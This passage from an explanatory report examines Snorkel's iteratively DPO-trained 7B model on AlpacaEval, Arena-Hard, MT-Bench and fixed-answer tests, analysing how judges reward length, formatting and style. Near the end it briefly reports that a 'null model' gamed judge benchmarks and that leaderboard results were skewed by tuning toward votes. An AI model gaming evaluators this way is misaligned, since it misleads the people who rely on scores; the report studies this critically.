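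He and colleagues suggest that labels from GPT-4 or from people would reduce the growth in length but cost much more. These labels might help less than they hope. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels from a crude rule based on model size.

### The reruns, round by round

Both teams started from Snorkel's base model and ran three rounds of DPO on pairs ranked by PairRM. Their results differ a good deal:

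| Rerun | Round | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | 20.44 | 23.81 | 1,723 |
| | 2 | 24.46 | 24.23 | 2,028 |
| | 3 | 23.39 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
| He and colleagues | 1 | 30.71 | 25.35 | 2,369 |
| | 2 | 32.54 | 26.92 | 2,529 |
| | 3 | 37.64 | 29.95 | 2,736 |

The first round is the most informative. Answers grew by 47 characters in one rerun and by 693 in the other. The LC win rates rose by similar amounts, 6.7 and 8.2 points, but the raw win rates rose by 5.7 and 16.0. Most of the extra ten raw points in the second rerun therefore appear to come from longer answers. The first rerun is the best evidence that the recipe can raise win rates with almost no increase in length.

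After that, the reruns had different results. In Wu and colleagues' rerun, two more rounds made answers 466 characters longer and raised the raw win rate by 3 points, but lowered the LC win rate. In He and colleagues' rerun, the same two rounds added 367 characters and raised the LC win rate by 4.6 points. Later rounds may therefore add mostly length or may make the answers better, and Snorkel's description of its recipe isn't enough to tell which.

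The number of passes over the data may explain some of the later divergence. In their last two rounds, He and colleagues kept models from the third and fourth passes, while Wu and colleagues kept models from the first. Both used a single pass in the first round, so the number of passes cannot explain the gap there. A different $\beta$ is one possible explanation for that gap, given what Park and colleagues found.

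The last model in the second rerun gives answers of the same average length as Snorkel's, 2,736 characters, perhaps by coincidence. Its raw win rate is 7.4 points higher than Snorkel's and its LC win rate is 3.6 points higher. Another company, Contextual AI, used the same base model, prompts and reward model but replaced DPO with KTO, a method that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad instead of in pairs. Its model had a raw win rate of 33.23% and an LC win rate of 29.71%, both higher than Snorkel's, with shorter answers averaging 2,521 characters.

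Even with the same ranking method, the loss function affects answer length. Wu and colleagues tried a third method, IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of pushing them further and further apart. In their results table, IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters after three rounds, compared with 2,189 for DPO and 2,163 for their own method.

### Whether length deserves a correction

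The analyses above treat length as a nuisance, but Hu and colleagues tested their view that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, its win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues then compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, using comparison answers of similar length. The DPO models still improved, but by less than on standard AlpacaEval, the same pattern as in Snorkel's scores.

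Humans also prefer longer answers, as AlpacaEval's own annotations show. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for speech models, puts this bias at 12.9% for human raters and 17.3% for LLM judges. If chat answers are similar, people share about three quarters of the judge's preference for length, and a correction that removes all of it removes too much to predict what people would choose. Still, the LC ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's human votes than the raw ranking did, so on that leaderboard the full correction seems to have been more accurate than none.

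A preference for fuller answers distorts a score more when the fuller answer is wrong more often. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges of answers about images were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, but barely better than chance when it was wrong in half. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that removing length signals from a reward model helped on difficult prompts but hurt where simple cues were enough to find the better answer.

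Length control also does not remove a judge's other preferences. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a regression to estimate how much LLM judges favour their own answers and those of related models, and adding a length term hardly changed the estimates.

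## Whether the improvement appeared on other tests

In April 2024, three months after Snorkel's model appeared, LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, announced Arena-Hard in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The benchmark had 500 difficult prompts, and its first leaderboard included both Snorkel's model and the base model.

### Harder prompts

LMSYS started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena and used software to group them into more than 4,000 topics. A language model then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, problem-solving and a need for technical accuracy. The team kept 250 topics whose prompts averaged at least six out of seven, and drew two prompts at random from each. Most of the resulting 500 prompts pose a well-defined technical problem.

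GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, compares the tested model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It writes its own answer to each prompt first, then picks one of five verdicts that range from much better to much worse. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a win rate against GPT-4-0314, and a heavy loss lowers that rate more than a narrow one.

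| Model | Score | 95% interval | Average tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4-0314 | 50.0 | (fixed) | 423 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9 | 35.7 to 39.9 | 354 |
| Snorkel's model | 20.7 | 18.5 to 22.2 | 564 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.6 | 18.1 to 22.4 | 585 |
| Base model | 12.6 | 11.0 to 13.9 | 541 |

Snorkel's training raised the score by 8.1 points, and the intervals are far apart. Answers grew by only 4%, compared with 63% on AlpacaEval, perhaps because the base model already gave long answers to technical prompts. A gain this large with so little added length is the best evidence that the training did more than lengthen answers.

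LMSYS also measured the effect of answer length on scores in this benchmark. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible added 93 tokens to its average answer and 6.7 points to its score. Snorkel's model gained more than that with 23 extra tokens.

The size of the Arena-Hard gain also fits the length-controlled AlpacaEval result. Training multiplied the model's odds of winning by about 1.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with 2.5 on AlpacaEval before the length correction and 1.7 after it. The two benchmarks have different prompts and opponents, so the close match may be partly luck, but it is what one would expect if the correction was about the right size.

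### The comparison with GPT-4

The model's standing against its rivals held up much less well on other tests. GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version, had a raw win rate of 15.8 on AlpacaEval, about half of Snorkel's. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4-0613 scored 37.9 to Snorkel's 20.7, and its answers were more than a third shorter.

A Bradley–Terry calculation shows how complete the reversal is. If two models have win rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ against the same opponent, the predicted chance that A beats B is

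$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{o_A}{o_A + o_B}, \qquad o = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The Arena-Hard scores give odds of 0.61 for GPT-4-0613 and 0.26 for Snorkel's model, so GPT-4-0613 should win about 70% of their direct comparisons. The raw AlpacaEval scores give odds of 0.19 for GPT-4-0613 and 0.43 for Snorkel's model, so Snorkel's model should win about 70%.

GPT-4-0613 was one of several models that scored below Snorkel's on AlpacaEval but above it on Arena-Hard. Wu and colleagues list eight models with lower raw AlpacaEval scores than Snorkel's, and six of them scored higher on Arena-Hard, though the intervals overlap for Claude 2 and Mixtral-8x7B. Snorkel's model ranked 23rd of the 36 models on the Arena-Hard leaderboard and its base model ranked 31st, which is a real improvement for a 7-billion-parameter model but far from second or third place.

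One explanation is that most competent models can handle AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions, so presentation decides many comparisons, whereas on a hard technical prompt one of the answers is often wrong. Another is the judging procedure, since a judge that has worked out its own answer should catch more errors. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) give some support to the second explanation in *Style Outweighs Substance*. When they replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking of models barely changed. The choice of comparison model and the instructions to the judge mattered more.

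The reversal depends on the judge. When LMSYS used Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4-0613 fell from 37.9 to 30.6, while Starling-LM-7B-beta, another 7-billion-parameter chat model, rose from 23.0 to 45.0. LMSYS published no Claude score for Snorkel's model, but its score under GPT-4 Turbo was close to Starling's, so Claude might have ranked it above GPT-4-0613 too. GPT-4 Turbo seems more trustworthy here because its rankings had 89.1% agreement with Chatbot Arena's human votes, compared with 66.7% for Claude's, and because Claude was more lenient about small mistakes that ruin an answer in coding and mathematics.

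AlpacaEval's raw ranking was therefore a poor guide to which model could do harder tasks. A user who relied on it to choose between Snorkel's model and GPT-4-0613 for programming would have picked the weaker model.

### A baseline for later papers

Most of the model's other published scores come from research on preference optimisation, the family of training methods that includes DPO. Snorkel's model is a convenient baseline because researchers who copy its set-up, as Wu and colleagues did, can attribute most of any difference in scores to the training method. A model trained with their method, SPPO, scored 23.3 on Arena-Hard after three rounds.

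Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still use Snorkel's model as a comparison in *S-SPPO*, a refinement of SPPO, and call the model "widely-used". However, their figures for it are the same as those in the 2024 paper, and they left its entries blank when they scored other models with a second judge. The model's appearance in several results tables is therefore not evidence that several teams measured it.

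Other researchers used Snorkel's training method rather than its scores. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites Snorkel for training on the best and worst of five answers and for updating the reference model in every round, though Snorkel's own description omits the updates.

### Conversation and fixed answers

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10 without comparing it to another model's. Wu and colleagues report an average of 7.51 for the base model and 7.58 for Snorkel's.

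That difference is too small to be meaningful. He and colleagues scored the same base model at 7.64, so two measurements of one model differ by almost twice Snorkel's gain. MT-Bench also distinguishes poorly between models. LMSYS found that the benchmark could confidently separate only 22.6% of pairs among 20 well-known models, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

The models from both reruns of Snorkel's recipe scored lower on MT-Bench than the base model. After three rounds, Wu and colleagues' DPO model scored 7.09 and He and colleagues' scored 7.43. In He and colleagues' rerun, the average for five general categories stayed at 9.14. MT-Bench has eight categories of equal size, so the drop must have come from the other three, presumably reasoning, mathematics and coding.

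Tests with fixed answers remove the judge altogether. Wu and colleagues ran the six on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard:

| Test | Base model | Snorkel's model | DPO rerun, round 3 | SPPO, round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC (school science) | 63.65 | 66.04 | 65.19 | 65.36 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 66.85 | 70.86 | 67.89 | 69.97 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 77.98 | 77.74 | 77.27 | 76.80 |
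| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 41.93 | 36.77 | 32.30 | 42.68 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 84.89 | 85.64 | 85.49 | 85.16 |
| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 59.15 | 60.83 | 59.00 | 58.45 |
| Average | 65.74 | 66.31 | 64.52 | 66.40 |

The average rose by 0.6 points, but two scores changed much more. TruthfulQA rose by 4.0 points and GSM8K fell by 5.2. Snorkel's model solved 485 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, compared with 553 for the base model.

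GSM8K is the only one of the six tests on which the model must write out a solution. The others test which of several given options the model assigns the highest probability, so longer or better-formatted answers cannot raise the score. The gains on TruthfulQA, ARC and MMLU are therefore modest evidence of improvement that a judge's preferences cannot explain. The loss on GSM8K is harder to interpret, because the model may have become worse at arithmetic reasoning or may follow the answer format that the scoring software requires less often.

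Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", the idea that training a model toward human preferences can weaken its other abilities. Their own results show that training on PairRM's rankings doesn't always have this effect. SPPO used the same reward model and ended slightly above the base model on GSM8K, while their DPO rerun lost almost ten points, most of them in the third round.

### One judge for two benchmarks

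AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard used the same judge, so they are not fully independent confirmations of Snorkel's gain. *AIR* (2025) identifies AlpacaEval 2.0's judge as the GPT-4 Turbo preview of 6 November 2023, which also judged Arena-Hard. If its judgments favor a feature that PairRM also rewards, that feature will raise both scores. The two benchmarks show that the gain holds when the prompts, opponent and judging instructions change, but they don't show whether it would hold with a different judge.

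Changing the judge can matter a good deal. For *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024), researchers ran Arena-Hard with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4 Turbo and found a significant discrepancy with an earlier paper's results, which they put down to the judge. Chen and colleagues rescored the third-round SPPO model on AlpacaEval with a second GPT-4 judge, and its raw win rate went from 31.0 to 39.5. The base model's barely moved. (The answers were also slightly longer in the second test, so the judge may not account for all of the difference.)

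There appears to be no published human evaluation of Snorkel's model. LMSYS listed the top 20 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, that also appeared on AlpacaEval, and Snorkel's was not among them. The list extends down to Llama-2-70b-chat and Vicuna-33B, which both scored well below Snorkel's model on Arena-Hard, so Snorkel's model was most likely absent because Chatbot Arena's users never voted on it.

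### What a judge's score can establish

Arena-Hard shows that length wasn't everything. It leaves open whether the rest of the gain came from better content or from other features of style. Feuer and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing Arena-Hard's instructions. In addition to an overall verdict, they asked the judge for verdicts on five criteria, and they repeated the exercise with four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaged over the judges, the correlations with the overall score were:

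| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---:|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that favors an answer for any reason may then rate its style highly. Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which they changed the answers of their best-scoring model in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Reversing one important fact in each answer cut the score by 13%. Compressing the answers, with instructions to keep every factual claim, cut it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone cut it by 96%.

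The experiment does not prove that the judge gives more weight to tone than to truth, because a single false statement in a long answer is easier to miss than sarcasm on every line. Either way, a model that becomes more polished will gain more on the benchmark than one that makes slightly fewer mistakes.

The same team compared three models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard scores rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while accuracy on tests of world knowledge fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8. Snorkel's model also gained a lot in the judge's scoring and changed little on other tests, but its MMLU score rose, so it did not suffer a general loss of knowledge.

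Zhang and colleagues tested formatting features one at a time. They collected answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two otherwise identical versions. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted version about half the time. Across 200 pairs per feature, GPT-4 Turbo chose it 89.5% of the time for bold text, 86.75% for emojis and 75.75% for lists.

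People share some of these preferences, but less strongly. In a set of Chatbot Arena votes, 38.8% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the figures were 61.7% and 50.0%. People and GPT-4 differed more on bold text, which appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers in the human votes, but 42.8% and 16.8% in GPT-4's verdicts. We can't tell from these counts whether the formatting caused the wins, since answers with lists may also be better organised.

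Zhang and colleagues then tested iterative DPO with a biased reward model. They added data favouring bold text and lists to a reward model's training set, about 2% of the total, and used the resulting model to train a Llama 3 model on three batches of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After the first batch, the Llama 3 model used these formats about as often as one trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, and the later rounds raised the rate further. A format bias in the reward model can therefore grow from round to round in a loop like Snorkel's, much as a length bias can.

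That makes it plausible that formatting contributed to Snorkel's scores, but it does not show by how much. Zhang and colleagues introduced the bias deliberately and did not test PairRM. They also found weaker format preferences in UltraFeedback, part of PairRM's training data, than in GPT-4's AlpacaEval judgments. This may be because GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback's answers on specific qualities such as truthfulness.

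*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant output to every prompt, reached an 86.5% LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. Nothing suggests that Snorkel did anything similar. For an ordinary model, a higher judge score is still some evidence of better answers, and that evidence is stronger when the prompts are hard, the answers being compared are similar in length and scores on tests with fixed answers also rise. Snorkel's gain over its base model meets the first two conditions and partly meets the third.

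### Human votes have their own distortions

A Chatbot Arena result for Snorkel's model would have been useful but not conclusive. Feuer and colleagues compared how benchmarks ranked eight leading models. Chatbot Arena's rankings correlated at 0.81 with those of Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as judge, and at 0.65 and 0.68 with those of LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with fixed answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at 0.94. Eight models are too few for precise figures, but Chatbot Arena's human votes seem to measure something between a judge's preferences and correctness.

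Companies can also skew a human-vote leaderboard in their favour. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million Chatbot Arena comparisons of 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This selection works like best-of-16, but it picks among whole models instead of responses. If 27 equally good versions differed only through chance in the voting, the top one would score about two standard errors above its true strength.

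Models can also be trained to win human votes, just as they can be trained to score well on PairRM. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clear that its public entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its Arena-Hard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, so a high score may partly reflect training on the kind of questions Arena users ask. Snorkel's training prompts came from UltraFeedback, so this is less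 of a concern for its score than for the scores of companies with Arena data.

### The benchmarks in 2026

Neither automatic benchmark shows much sign of maintenance. The software-tracking site beam marks AlpacaEval's code as stale on its page *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, with the last change about a year earlier. Version 0.6.2 went back to the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, according to tatsu-lab's release notes. AlpacaEval's standard correction still adjusts only for length.

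Arena-Hard had a larger overhaul. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and it uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. It also offers "style control", which accounts for features such as token count. These changes address two weaknesses in the 2024 comparison, but the scores for Snorkel's model come from the old version. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page shows no update to the collection since April 2025 or to the dataset since May 2025. The human-vote leaderboards are still active, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists models added in October 2026.

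Researchers still report the old benchmarks. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and Chen and colleagues both use AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and version 0.1 of Arena-Hard. Chen and colleagues chose that version to match the set-up of the 2024 SPPO paper. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026) uses AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests.

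Keeping an old benchmark lets researchers reuse published baselines, including Snorkel's, but it also preserves the old judge's preferences. Updating the benchmark makes new results no longer comparable with those baselines. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) reports length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o and notes that the earlier results listed beside them are not comparable, because they came from a different starting model and were measured against GPT-4 Turbo.
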